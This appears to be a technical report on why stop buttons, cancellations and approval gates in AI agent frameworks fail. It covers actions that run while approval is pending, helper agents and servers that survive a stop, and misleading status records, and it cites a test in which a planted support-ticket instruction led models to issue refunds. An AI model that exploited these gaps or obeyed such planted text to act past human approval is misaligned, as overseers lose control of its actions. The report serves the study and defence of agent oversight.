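Even an immediate stop cannot undo some actions that an agent has already completed. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the traveller still has to pay for it. A stop would have prevented this only if it had arrived before the airline accepted the booking.

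### What public reports can show

Khan and Joshi both made sure a call was running when the stop or timeout arrived, so their tests show what happens in that situation but not how often people encounter it.

Khan also looked for failures that users had reported publicly. None of the 11 direct incidents in an initial collection involved cancellation. A wider search of the six frameworks' issue trackers produced 130 candidate reports, including two more direct incidents, both about cancellation. In one, a LangGraph workflow nested inside another did not stop when it received the cancellation error. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan's own timeout test on LlamaIndex found no failure, so the result may depend on how the handler was written.

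These 13 incidents don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs people stopped without trouble. The count of two cancellation failures also doesn't show that they are rarer than the other kinds. Most of the reports come from the framework with the largest public tracker, and someone who sees "stopped" and never checks the result won't know to report a failure. The search also found users asking how to stop a running agent at all, which Khan takes as a sign that the frameworks define cancellation poorly.

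Zhan and colleagues provide some evidence that late effects are uncommon in certain kinds of work. In 24 runs, they introduced faults into test workflows and used LangGraph's cancel command after an alert. None of the runs produced a faulty action at a protected destination after the alert. Across their benchmark workflows, 76 harmful actions were still preventable when the alert came, and the agents had already issued only 1 of them. A stop could prevent the other 75 without interrupting a running tool. A coding agent that spends most of its time in long shell commands is much more likely to have a call running when someone presses stop.

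## Parallel actions that run while the agent waits for approval

A person can also stop an agent before it acts by requiring approval for certain actions. Many frameworks call the pause for approval an interrupt, which is different from interrupting a running agent with Escape. The pause can fail when an agent starts several actions at once, because the pause may hold one action while the others run.

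### How an interrupt works

LangGraph represents an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a piece of code, such as a model request or a tool call, and the connections between nodes determine what runs next. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a node pauses by calling a function that raises a special exception. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the state of the graph and returns control to the program that started the run. That program asks a person for approval, and the graph waits indefinitely for the answer.

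Developers usually put the approval step directly before the action. A recipe in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) drafts a decision, scores its risk and, if the risk is high, pauses for a reviewer before it finalises anything. A high-risk decision can reach the last node only through this pause, so a rejection comes in time to stop it.

### How a refund gets past the gate

Problems start when branches of the graph run in parallel. Suppose a customer asks for an 80-euro refund, and the model makes two calls, one to look up the customer and one to issue the refund. The developer has put the approval gate on the lookup branch so that staff can see the customer's record before deciding. The refund is on the other branch, so it can go through before staff approve it.

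1. The harness starts both branches in the same step.
2. The lookup branch fetches the record, reaches the gate and pauses.
3. The refund branch has no gate, so it sends the refund to the payment service, which accepts it.
4. The step ends, and the harness shows the staff member the record and the question.
5. The staff member sees that the customer has already had a refund and clicks "Reject".
6. The harness records the rejection, but the money has gone.

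Khan calls this a sibling leak because the gate and the action are separate branches, or siblings, of the same step. The staff member could not have prevented it by answering faster, because the question appeared only after the payment service had accepted the refund.

If the developer had attached the approval gate to the refund call itself, the refund would have waited while the harmless lookup ran. The Agents SDK supports this. According to OpenAI, a call that needs approval does not run without a decision, and the run pauses at the end of the turn with a list of every call still waiting for approval.

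Gating individual calls still leaves a gap when one reply contains two consequential calls and only one is gated. An agent might issue a software deployment that needs approval together with an announcement that doesn't. The announcement goes out while the agent waits, so if the person then rejects the deployment, customers have already read about a release that didn't happen.

A rejection can also fail without a second branch. LangChain lets developers supply a rule that determines whether a particular tool call needs review. The rule runs again when the agent resumes, and LangChain warns that if the call no longer needs review, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. For example, if refunds need approval only outside office hours, and the office opens at 9:00, a refund that paused at 8:55 could go through at 9:05 despite a rejection.

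### The leak in five implementations

For approvals, Khan's definition of a reliable stop requires that no gated effect of a run occur between the pause and the decision, and that a rejected effect never occur. Khan tested these requirements with the same kind of model-free program used for the cancellations, but with an approval gate and an action with a side effect in one step. Before running the programs, Khan defined a violation as a log entry from the action while the run was waiting for approval.

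All five implementations with a gate before the action failed: LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs. LangGraph runs nodes in rounds, LlamaIndex reacts to events, Microsoft's framework passes messages between components, and the OpenAI SDK runs the parallel calls in a model's reply. The same failure in four different schedulers is unlikely to be one programmer's mistake.

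CrewAI, the sixth framework in the study, collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval step that an action could bypass. Temporal, the engine for long-running work, also let the sibling action run while another branch waited for approval. Khan does not count this as a broken guarantee, because Temporal's documentation never implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

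Khan then varied how long the LangGraph program waited before rejecting, from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each of five settings. The sibling action ran during the pause every time. In a separate demonstration the action was a real web request to a local server, and it arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

### Which actions run during the pause

LangGraph runs nodes in rounds called supersteps. Atomic Object's *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think* explains that a new superstep begins only after all the active nodes have completed. An interrupt therefore prevents the next superstep from starting but lets the other nodes in the current one finish.

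Khan tested 1,000 randomly generated workflows of three to eight nodes. Each had one approval gate in a random position and one to three actions with side effects, and the other nodes only read data. Whether an action ran while the workflow waited for approval depended entirely on its position relative to the gate.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
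| On another branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the gate, on a path that depends on it | 0 of 363 |

In *What is the situation of supersteps in a graph containing interrupted subgraph*, a LangGraph user posted a run that follows the same order. The node that shared a step with the interrupt ran before the user resumed the graph, and the later nodes ran afterwards.

A developer who draws the whole graph can therefore see which actions could run without approval. Moving the refund to a later step keeps it from running during the pause, but the staff member can block it only if it also depends on their answer. Otherwise, it can run once the graph resumes, even if the answer was no. The safe position is after the approval gate, where all 363 actions waited.

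When a model chooses the tool calls, though, the developer doesn't know in advance which actions will share a step. How often the leak can occur then depends on how often models put the wrong calls in the same step.

### How often models issue the triggering plan

Khan first measured how often a model issues a consequential call and a harmless lookup in the same reply. Each model attempted ten tasks 100 times each. Five tasks had a single outcome, and five had the form "look up X and then do Y". The prompts did not mention tool names or simultaneous actions. Each run ended when the model issued the consequential call, which the program never executed.

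The second experiment connected live models to LangGraph for the three tasks most likely to produce the plan. When a reply contained the plan, the program ran a graph with an approval gate on one branch and the consequential action on the other. In a third experiment, a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund.

| Model | Issued the plan, ten tasks | Leaked, three selected tasks | Issued the plan, planted instruction |
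|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 | 95 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 | 19 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 | 7 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 | Not tested |

The first column counts only runs in which the model called the consequential tool. DeepSeek's entries come from two versions of its model.

Of the 1,200 runs on the selected tasks, 215 leaked, including every run in which a model issued the plan. When Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs on two other frameworks, all 121 such plans leaked on LlamaIndex and all 143 leaked on LangGraph.js. Khan points out that the scheduling tests predicted this, so the uncertainty is in how often models issue the plan.

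The figure of 215 also depends on where Khan put the gate. The graph always placed the consequential action in parallel with the approval gate instead of after it. A harness that attached the gate to the consequential call would have held that call and run only the harmless lookup. The result therefore doesn't measure how often agents fail when each sensitive call requires approval.

The two models with the highest rates, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from May and December 2024, well before Khan published the results in July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-flash (the model that produced DeepSeek's result on the ten tasks) are from 2026. These results don't establish that rates are falling in newer models, because the models come from different companies and Khan did not compare generations of one company's models on equal terms.

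The service that delivers a model can also cause a low rate. When Khan reached Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, all three almost never issued the plan. Khan then removed the consequential tool, leaving two harmless lookups. GPT-4o still issued both lookups together in 12 of 15 trials, but the other three never did in 90 trials, so their low rates were not evidence of caution. On a cleanup task run through another provider, Llama issued the plan in 57 of the 63 classifiable runs in which it called the consequential tool. DeepSeek still never issued the plan on its own company's service.

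#### Tasks Khan did not write

The ten tasks were designed to make the plan possible. For comparison, Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude working through episodes of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service. Across 431 turns with tool calls, the models sometimes issued several lookups together but mostly made writes (calls that change something, such as cancelling an order) one at a time. None of the 71 replies with a write also contained a lookup, so the plan from the earlier experiments never appeared.

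GPT-4o put two or more writes in one reply in 9 of its 52 replies with writes, and Claude never did. Pairing a write with a lookup was more common in some of the designed tasks, but multiple writes are more dangerous when gates apply to individual calls, because the second write may have no gate.

Khan then gave GPT-4o five jobs that each required two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, or merging code and announcing it. The model issued both actions in a single reply in all 500 runs. Khan concludes that the risk comes from the task, because models act one step at a time in exploratory work but issue actions together when a job has two independent effects.

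The benchmark results only partly fit that explanation. The reference solutions require at least two writes in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks, yet Claude never combined writes, and GPT-4o did so in about one reply in six. Task structure and the model both matter. The 500-run test covered only one model, on jobs Khan chose because they had two effects.

Nobody has measured how often this happens to people using agents. None of the incident reports that Khan collected describes an action running while the user decided whether to approve something. As with cancellations, though, a lack of reports doesn't show that the failure is rare.

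### Why concurrency and a full pause conflict

Khan argues that a framework cannot fix the leak without giving something up. Khan assumes that branches of one step can run at the same time and that their effects occur independently. Khan also assumes that a gate pauses only its own branch, and that nobody can answer the gate until the step returns control to the calling program.

When a step contains a gated action and another action with a side effect, the other action can take effect irreversibly while approval is still pending. If nothing delays it, its effect leaks before the decision. If the step's own scheduler delays it, actions with effects must wait behind the gate, and the framework can't run them concurrently. The remaining option is for a component outside the step's schedule to hold each effect until it has checked for a decision. Khan's SoundGate does this, but a framework could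 also build in such a component.

These possibilities are exhaustive almost by definition, so the strength of the argument depends on its assumptions. Developers can avoid the conflict by placing the second action after the gate, so that the two no longer share a step. They can also drop the second assumption by making the gate pause everything.

LangChain already offers a way to do that with its ready-made approval layer, which reads the model's whole reply before running any tool. In the default "batched" mode, if even one call needs approval, none of the calls in that reply runs until the person has answered. Khan writes that none of the measured frameworks gives up concurrency in this way. That is true of LangGraph itself, which Khan tested without this layer, but not of the layer.

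The delay from holding calls that didn't need approval depends on how long those calls take. In the code change that introduced this behaviour, the LangChain maintainer sydney-runkle (2025) acknowledged that long-running tools could slow things down, but argued that the delay is usually tolerable because the model can't continue until every tool has finished anyway. If a person takes five minutes to answer and the other call is a one-second lookup, holding the lookup adds one second. If the other call is a four-minute report, the step takes nine minutes instead of five.

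Running every step in sequence would slow the agent much more than LangChain's batched mode does, because batched mode holds calls back only when one of them needs approval. In a worked example of a code repair from *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), a loop that runs one action at a time needs 11 turns, while a harness that runs independent actions together needs 6 rounds.

LangChain nevertheless plans to make its newer "per-call" mode the default in the next major release, and recommends it for new agents. In this mode, each gated call pauses separately and the others start immediately. In LangChain's example, a model asks to write a file, run a database command and read some data, and the data read runs right away while the other two wait. This is safe for a read, but if the ungated call sent an announcement, the announcement would go out during the pause. The current default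 would hold it.

Running calls one at a time, which drops the first assumption, does not guarantee safety either. If the announcement comes before the deployment in the model's list, the harness sends the announcement before it reaches the gate. This is not a leak in Khan's sense, because the pause has not begun, but the announcement has still gone out by the time someone rejects the deployment. Batched mode avoids this problem because it checks for gated calls before running any.

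### Whether it is a fault

A framework developer could reply that pausing only one branch is intended. People use parallel branches so that one slow task does not hold up the rest, and a person's approval may take hours. In *How to handle async manager approval (HITL) while still allowing user interaction*, a developer in the entertainment industry describes an agent that needs a manager's approval for large offers, and wants the user to be able to keep asking the agent about other things while the manager decides.

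The Python version of Strands Agents, another library for building agents, lets a developer pause either a single call or the whole batch. According to its documentation, when only a single call is paused, concurrent tools without an interrupt still execute. In an example from Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, an agent is asked to read a settings file and delete old logs, and only the deletion waits for approval.

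Other descriptions suggest a complete halt. LangChain describes LangGraph's interrupts as a way to "pause graph execution", and OpenAI writes that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also says that graph execution pauses and control returns to the caller. The developer with the manager's approval had also thought an interrupt would stop the entire agent. Microsoft's tutorial *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* includes a sample request that mixes ordinary weather lookups with one that needs approval, but doesn't explain whether the ordinary lookups run before the person answers.

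Khan accepts that unrelated branches should keep running, but objects that someone who requires approval before a refund expects the refund to wait, without thinking about how the framework schedules its branches. LangGraph does hold the refund when the gate is in front of it, as the 363 withheld actions show. The dispute is therefore about actions on other branches, and the useful test is whether the person would still want the action after refusing approval. For example, they would still want a customer lookup, but not an announcement of the deployment they rejected.

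A framework can't tell from the tool calls alone that an announcement depends on a deployment still awaiting approval, but the developer often can. They can require approval for the announcement too, or hold the whole batch whenever any call in it needs approval. If they let other actions run, the approval prompt should list those already finished, so that a person who rejects the deployment knows there is an announcement to retract.

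## Background processes and helper agents that outlive the stop

An agent's turn can end while programs it started keep running. A development server may continue to serve pages, a file watcher may rebuild the project after every change, or a helper agent may go on editing files. Sometimes the harness tried to kill the program and failed. In other cases, the developers decided that a stop should leave it running. The two cases look the same from the outside, but they differ in how the harness uses the operating system's means of ending programs.

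### How an operating system ends a program

On Linux and macOS, one program stops another by sending it a signal, a numbered message that the operating system delivers. Pressing Ctrl+C in an ordinary terminal sends the interrupt signal, SIGINT. To end a command, a harness usually sends SIGTERM, a request to terminate, and may follow it with SIGKILL, which no program can catch or ignore.

SIGINT and SIGTERM end a program by default, but the program can install a handler that does something else. The R Blog's *(Not) interrupting background tasks with Ctrl+C* describes the handler in R, a programming language for statistics. The handler only records that an interrupt is pending, and R responds when it next reaches a safe point. An agent's control loop works the same way when it checks a "cancelled" flag between tool calls.

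Pressing Ctrl+C makes the terminal send SIGINT to every process in the foreground process group and to no others. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process joins its parent's group unless the program that launches it puts it in a different one. Starting a process in its own session, a larger unit that contains process groups, separates it from the terminal altogether.

A signal sent to one process by its number reaches only that process. If the process dies, its children keep running and the operating system assigns them a new parent.

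Unix shells protect background jobs from Ctrl+C in two ways. A shell that a person is typing into normally puts each background job in its own process group, so the job doesn't receive the SIGINT that Ctrl+C sends. A shell that another program launched typically leaves the job in the same group and sets it to ignore SIGINT, a setting that the job's children inherit. The second method fails if the job installs its own SIGINT handler without checking the inherited setting, as older versions of R did.

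On Windows, by contrast, the option for creating a "new process group" only makes the child start out ignoring Ctrl+C, and the child can turn Ctrl+C back on. Windows has a separate feature called jobs for handling several processes as a unit. A harness that runs on both systems therefore needs two ways of killing a command and its children.

### Which kill reaches the server

Suppose an agent runs `npm run dev`, a common command for starting a web project's development server. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts npm, and npm starts the server, which listens on port 3000. The table applies if each program ends when it receives a signal and does not pass the signal on.

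| What happens | Shell | npm | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terminal signals the foreground group, and all three are in it | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| The terminal signals the foreground group, but the harness gave the shell its own group | Runs on | Runs on | Runs on |
| The harness signals the shell alone | Ends | Runs on | Runs on |
| The harness signals the shell's whole group | Ends | Ends | Ends |
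| The harness signals the shell's group, but the server has its own session | Ends | Ends | Runs on |

Signalling only the shell is an easy mistake, because the harness receives the shell's process number when it starts the command. When the shell exits, the harness records the command as finished, but the server still holds port 3000. The agent's next attempt to start a server may fail because the port is taken, or it may start a second server on another port.

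Signalling the whole process group fixes that case but not the one in the last row. A command written to survive a closed terminal moves the server into its own session, and models sometimes write such commands to keep a server running. To stop such a server, the harness has to keep its own record of what it started or run everything inside a container that it can shut down as a whole.

The first two rows matter less for agents than for ordinary terminal programs. An agent with a full-screen interface usually turns off the terminal's handling of Ctrl+C and reads Ctrl+C as an ordinary keypress. The harness must then send any signal itself, so its developers decide which processes Ctrl+C kills.

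### Codex and its background terminals

Until March 2026, interrupting a turn in Codex with Ctrl+C or Escape also killed every long-running shell, or "background terminal", that the agent had started. In *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, friel-openai (2026) called this surprising for people who run development servers or file watchers, and removed the behavior. Since Codex 0.115.0, an interrupt ends the turn but leaves these terminals running. The user can end them by typing `/stop`, previously named `/clean`.

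The change includes a test that starts a long-running process, interrupts the turn, waits until Codex reports the turn as aborted, and checks that the process is still alive. The test then runs the cleanup command and waits for the process to exit. The earlier version of the test required the interrupt to end the process.

Codex does not distinguish servers from other commands here. When the model runs a command through the component that manages these terminals, Codex waits briefly for output. If the command is still running after that, Codex returns control to the model and keeps the command alive. Before March, Codex recorded a live command only after this wait, so an interrupt during the wait could discard Codex's only handle to the process and kill it. friel-openai moved the recording ahead of the wait, so even a command that has just started survives an interrupt.

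If the agent in the Downloads example had run its sixty deletions as one such command, pressing Escape would have ended the turn, but judging by the code, the deletions would have continued until the user typed `/stop`. An interrupt still stops JavaScript that the agent is running in Codex's built-in interpreter.

#### What Codex tells the model and other programs

After an interrupt, Codex adds a note to the conversation for the model. The note's description of running processes changed from "were terminated" to "may still be running in the background". Both versions include a warning that aborted commands may have partly run and that the model should check the current state before trying again.

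A model acting on the old wording could start a second server beside the first, or tell the user that nothing was running. The new wording is accurate but doesn't name the processes, so the model has to check which ones are still running.

Other programs, such as code editors, can control Codex through its app server interface. The interface's documentation used to say that an interrupt cancelled running subprocesses and that the "interrupted" status meant Codex had finished cleaning up. Since the change, that status means only that the turn has ended. Stopping the terminals takes a separate request, which OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists as experimental and available only to programs that opt in to experimental features. An editor whose stop button sends only the interrupt will leave a server running in a terminal, even if the button worked as intended before March.

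#### Whether an interrupt should kill them

People often interrupt a coding agent to correct its course, and they want everything else to stay as it was. Daniel Vaughan's *Background Terminal* (2026), a guide to the feature, describes someone running an existing server in one terminal and a server for a new feature in another while Codex edits the code and checks it against both. In another example, a ten-minute test suite runs in the background while Codex works on the next task. If Escape killed background terminals, someone who pressed it in the ninth minute to correct a misunderstanding would lose the test run.

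There is also precedent for letting background tasks survive an interrupt. In R 4.3 and earlier, Ctrl+C killed background tasks as well as the current calculation. A user reported this as a bug, and R's developers fixed it by starting background tasks in a new process group. The R Blog notes that Unix shells already let such tasks keep running.

The comparison with a shell is imperfect because someone at a shell prompt started the background job and probably remembers it, while an agent's model may have started one twenty minutes earlier, in the middle of a long list of commands that nobody read. Even in R, background tasks often print nothing, and the user may not know they exist.

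Killing a harmless process also does less damage than leaving a harmful one running. Restarting a server takes seconds and repeating the test suite takes ten minutes, but nobody can take back an upload of private files or a script's changes to a live database. A harness should kill everything when a person presses Escape in alarm, but it can't distinguish that from a routine correction by the keypress alone, and routine corrections are probably much more common. OpenAI's choice is therefore defensible, provided that the person can see what is still running and can end it quickly.

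While background terminals exist, Codex shows their number and the commands for viewing and stopping them in a line at the bottom of the screen. Codex passes Khan's test when that line is visible, but the text can easily be cut off on a small screen. In OpenAI's own test image of a window 50 characters wide, it ends after "/s", partway through the `/stop` command.

#### Limits of /stop

In OpenClaw, `/stop` halts the agent, but in Codex it stops the current session's background terminals, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. Someone who has used both may type it to halt a Codex agent and instead shut down any servers running in those terminals. If they press Tab after typing `/stop` while Codex is working, Codex queues the command for the next turn, so it has no effect until the current turn ends.

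The command also ends every terminal at once. A user who wants to kill a runaway script must either stop a working server along with it or ask the agent to end only the script. *Stop background terminal by …*, a change proposed in a separate copy of the Codex code, would let the user stop one terminal by adding its identifier to the command, while `/stop` alone would still end them all.

In August 2026, OpenAI added an interrupt hook to Codex, which can run the user's own script when someone interrupts a turn (Daniel Vaughan, *Codex CLI v0.150.0*, 2026). A user who prefers the old behaviour could in principle write a script that kills their servers, but they would have to set it up before they needed it.

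OpenAI's documentation still described `/stop` this way in May 2026. Codex changes quickly and had reached version 0.169.1 by November 18, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so the details may differ in current releases.

### Stopping a helper agent

A helper agent is harder to stop than a server because it makes decisions. A server left running mostly waits for requests, but a helper can start new commands, edit more files and, in some products, launch more helpers.

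A user may try to stop a helper agent before it exists. Codex's `/review` command starts a second agent to review code. Until a fix in 2026, Codex did not check for cancellation while setting up that agent. Traut explains in *Fix /review interrupt and TUI exit wedges* that if the user interrupted during setup, Codex could keep building the helper's session and leave the interface stuck. The fix makes the setup respond to cancellation.

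The same change addressed a related fault on exit. Codex's interface used to wait indefinitely for the app server to confirm that it had disconnected, so Ctrl+C appeared to do nothing if the server was already stuck. The interface now closes after a short wait even without confirmation, which returns the user to their shell, but the work it started may still be running.

Claude Code has separate controls for the main conversation and its helpers. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, Escape stops the current response or tool call. The user kills the session's background helper agents by pressing Ctrl+X and then Ctrl+K, and repeating the combination within three seconds to confirm. Unlike Codex's `/stop`, this command is only for helpers, and the documentation does not list background shell commands as something it stops.

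Pressing Ctrl+B once moves a running command or helper agent to the background. A person might do this to free the prompt, then notice a problem and press Escape out of habit. Escape would stop whatever the main agent was doing, but the background work would continue.

### Sessions that run without a window

A user who can't stop an agent can close the terminal window as a last resort. This ends an ordinary Claude Code session, because the session is tied to its terminal. If the user exits while helper agents are running, a dialog warns that the agents' work will stop and offers to move the session to the background instead.

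A background session is a full Claude Code conversation that doesn't need a terminal. A separate program called the supervisor runs it, and the user watches it through a screen called agent view. Anthropic states that detaching never stops the session. It keeps running if the user closes agent view or the shell, and if the computer sleeps, it resumes when the computer wakes. Shutting the computer down does stop it.

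Several familiar ways of quitting only detach the user from a background session. These include `/exit`, which would end an ordinary session, and pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt. This could mislead anyone who learned to kill helper agents with the double Ctrl+C that Anthropic introduced in version 2.1.49.

| Action in Claude Code | What ends | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | The current response or tool call | Background commands and helper agents |
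| Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, twice | Background helper agents in the session | Background commands |
| `/exit`, Ctrl+Z, or double Ctrl+C or Ctrl+D while attached to a background session | The person's view of the session | The whole session |
| `/stop` in the session, or Ctrl+X on its row in agent view | The session | Some background commands and helper agents |
| Deleting the session | The session and everything it carried over | Nothing listed |

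A person can also accidentally move an ordinary session to the background by pressing the left arrow key on an empty prompt. Shell commands that are still running, background helpers and scheduled tasks move with the conversation. Repeating tasks still start on schedule, whether or not anyone is attached. The supervisor shuts down sessions that have been idle and unattended for about an hour, but a session with a running helper or a pending scheduled task doesn't count as idle, so it stays up.

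#### What survives when the session stops

The fourth row of the table is less clear than the others. Anthropic says that when a session's process stops or restarts, the background commands and helper agents that Claude started in it carry over to the session's next process, but commands that a helper agent started end with the old one. This seems to mean that a development server can keep running after the session that launched it stops, depending on which agent ran the command. Users who want everything to end together can set the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BG_EXIT_HANDOFF` to 1.

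The supervisor restarts sessions to install updates and free memory. The carry-over prevents a routine update from killing people's servers and long builds, but it also keeps those processes running when someone wants to stop them. Killing the session's process from outside the program may not work either, because the supervisor restarts some sessions that exit unexpectedly.

Deleting a session is more thorough than stopping it, but it can destroy work. Claude usually gives a background session its own copy of the project, known as a worktree, before editing files. Deleting the session from agent view also removes a worktree that Claude created, including any uncommitted changes. The shell command `claude rm` instead keeps both the worktree and the session if there are uncommitted changes. In agent view, Ctrl+X stops a session and a second Ctrl+X within two seconds deletes it, so someone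 who presses the keys repeatedly in a panic may delete a session they only wanted to stop.

Agent view can also run plain shell commands as background jobs, which appear in the same list as Claude sessions. Replying `/stop` to a Claude session stops it at once, but sending it to a shell job types the text into the command's input, which most commands will ignore or treat as an error.

Helper agents do not have their own rows in agent view. Someone checking the list sees one session marked as working and has to open it to learn that the main agent is idle and three helpers are busy.

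#### Closing the window in Codex

Codex's app server similarly keeps a conversation loaded after the last program disconnects, until 30 minutes have passed with no activity and no connections. An agent that is still working counts as active, so closing the editor does not by itself end the run.

Closing the window in the terminal version of Codex is meant to shut the agent down, but until April 2026 the agent could skip its normal shutdown procedure. According to Traut's entry in the Codex *Commit Graph* (2026), the risk was greatest while an approval prompt was open, when a person may well close the window to refuse. Codex now treats a closed window as a request to shut down and cancels pending work and approvals before it exits.

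### A live process or a stale label

The harness keeps its own list of processes, and that list can be wrong. After a stop, a process shown on screen as "running" may have already exited, and one that isn't shown as running may still be active.

The more common complaint is that the harness still lists a finished process as running. *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING" for completed background commands*, a user's report on Google's developer forum, describes commands that the program showed as running for more than six hours, long after they had finished. The user could see the finished output in the terminal, but the agent couldn't and kept checking the command's status for five to ten minutes at a time. The user had to cancel, paste the output into the chat and tell the agent to continue. This happened several times in a normal session, and the user found no pattern in which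 commands triggered it.

Stopping an agent can itself make the count of running processes wrong. In one small harness, an interrupt sent a termination signal to each running process and then immediately aborted the code that was waiting for those processes to exit. That code also removed processes from the list once they exited, so the count stayed up after they died. The fix, in *fix stale process count after interrupt*, lets the waiting code run until it detects the exits, and aborts the turn directly only when no processes are running. This corrects the count, but a process that ignores the termination signal can presumably keep the turn from ending.

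Codex had a milder version of this problem. After `/stop`, its list of background terminals could still show old entries, because the interface removed each one only when it received a message that the process had ended. Traut changed the interface to clear the whole list as soon as it sends the stop command.

That removes the confusing entries but could cause the opposite error, because the list is now empty before Codex has confirmed that any process exited. If a process ignored the signal, or a child had moved to its own session, it would keep running while the person saw an empty list. This error is more harmful than the confusing entries, for the same reason as Crewroom's false "timed out" report. Showing "stopping" until Codex confirms the exit would avoid both.

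Labels for whole sessions can mislead too. Shutting down a computer ends the processes of all its Claude Code sessions in the same way, but Claude Code then labels the sessions differently. It shows a session that was working as "failed" if the session had made progress in the previous 48 hours, and as "stopped" if it had not. A session that was waiting for an answer stays under "Needs input".

A person has to look outside the harness to find out whether a process is still running. A running process appears in the operating system's process list, and a running server still responds on its port. A process that appears only in the agent's interface has ended. The check should match the command as well as the process number, because operating systems reuse numbers, and one copied from an old list may now belong to an unrelated program.

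## Cancelled work that starts again

A cancelled task can start again even after a stop that worked completely. The harness has killed the running command and dropped the queued calls, but it still has the conversation and may also have timers and instructions for restarting the session. The task can resume when the user types an unrelated question, when the software restarts after a fault, or when a scheduled wake-up fires.

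### What the next turn inherits

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so what it does next depends on how the stored conversation records the stop. In the Downloads example, the person stopped the agent after twenty deletions and then asked which files it had deleted. The harness could send either of these records.

| Part of the record | Without a marker | With a marker |
|---|---|---|
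| Original request | Back up the photos, delete the old installers, email the invoices | The same |
| Tool results | Upload started, deletion aborted, email not run | The same |
| Note from the harness | None | The person interrupted this task, and the model should not continue it unless they ask |
| New message | A question about which files are gone | The same |
| Natural next step | Answer, then delete the other forty installers and send the email | Answer and leave the rest alone |

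The tool results in the first version are true but leave out why the call aborted. A call can abort because a person stopped it, a time limit ran out or a connection dropped, and in the last two cases a good assistant would try again. The new question doesn't withdraw the original request either.

According to *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, Codex used to notify the user's program that a turn had been aborted but didn't record this in the conversation that the model receives. On the next turn, the model could resume the old work or repeat actions it had already taken, such as reopening pull requests (proposals to merge a code change).

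Codex now adds a hidden message to the conversation after every interrupt. It contains the turn's identifier, the reason for the interrupt and guidance, including "Do not continue or repeat work from that turn unless the user explicitly asks." A line about surviving background terminals was added later. Codex saves the message before it announces that the turn has aborted, because some programs reread the saved conversation as soon as they receive the announcement.

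The change includes a test that starts a 60-second command, interrupts it, sends a follow-up message and checks that the marker is in the next request. The test uses scripted replies instead of a live model, so it doesn't show that a model follows the marker.

### When the record gives the wrong reason

A harness can also record the wrong reason for a turn ending. A turn can end because of a finished answer, a stop, a spending cap or a failure, among other reasons, and Joshi argues that the harness should record exactly one reason each time. If it stores a cancelled turn as "completed", the model may later report that all sixty installers are gone.

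Other programs can make the same mistake. In all three runs where Joshi pressed Ctrl+C during a 30-second command in Crewroom's one-instruction mode, the process eventually exited with code 0, which programs use to report success. A script that runs an agent and then publishes the result would have published unfinished work.

The opposite error is to record a stop as a refusal. Joshi describes a stop that closes an open approval prompt and causes the harness to report to the model that the person denied the action and that the model should not retry it. Suppose the agent asks to email the invoices, and the person presses Escape to check a figure first. They then come back and write "the figures are fine, go on". The model has a record that they refused the email, so it may continue without sending it.

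Recording a stop as a refusal can also keep unwanted work going. A stop covers the whole task, but a refusal normally covers one action, leaving the model free to continue with the rest of the task or look for another way to do that action. If the person pressed Escape to halt everything, but this was recorded as declining the email, the model may still go ahead with the deletions.

Until August 2026, when a Claude Code session run by a script received the termination signal SIGTERM, Claude Code recorded an interrupted turn and "synthetic tool denials" before exiting. Anthropic (2026) changed this so that it no longer records either.

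Removing the denials makes the record more accurate, since nobody had refused anything. Removing the record of the interruption is harder to judge. If the signal came from a routine shutdown, the user probably wants the work to resume, but if the user killed the process because the agent was out of control, the saved conversation no longer contains evidence of the interruption. The process still exits with code 143, so the script that started it can detect the termination.

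Anthropic has since fixed two bugs that could omit a tool's or command's result after a stop, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Before version 2.1.333, pressing Escape during a tool call could send the person's queued message to the model without the interrupted tool's result, leaving the model with no record of how that action ended. Before version 2.1.335, a termination signal could leave a running command's result out of the transcript.

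Version 2.1.335, which Releasebot first detected on December 3, 2026, also added an "Interrupt" event that users' scripts can respond to. The event shows whether a person, another session or the system stopped the turn. A script could use this to restart work after a system fault but not after a person stops it.

### Restarts that undo a stop

Software that recovers from crashes has to distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop. Both can leave a saved conversation containing a request with no finished reply, but the person usually wants the work to continue after a crash and not after a stop. Joshi lists one case in which a marker left over from a crash survives a deliberate stop, and a later restart resumes the cancelled work. Joshi had not tested that case, but Claude Code's release notes contain several like it.

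In version 2.1.199, Anthropic fixed a fault in `claude stop`, a shell command that ends a background session. The stop could be "silently undone when it raced a background-agent respawn". A respawn is an automatic restart, and a race is a fault that depends on the exact timing of two operations. Anthropic did not publish the order of events, but it was probably something like this:

1. An agent's process dies. The supervisor that runs background sessions checks its records, finds that the session should be running and prepares a new process.
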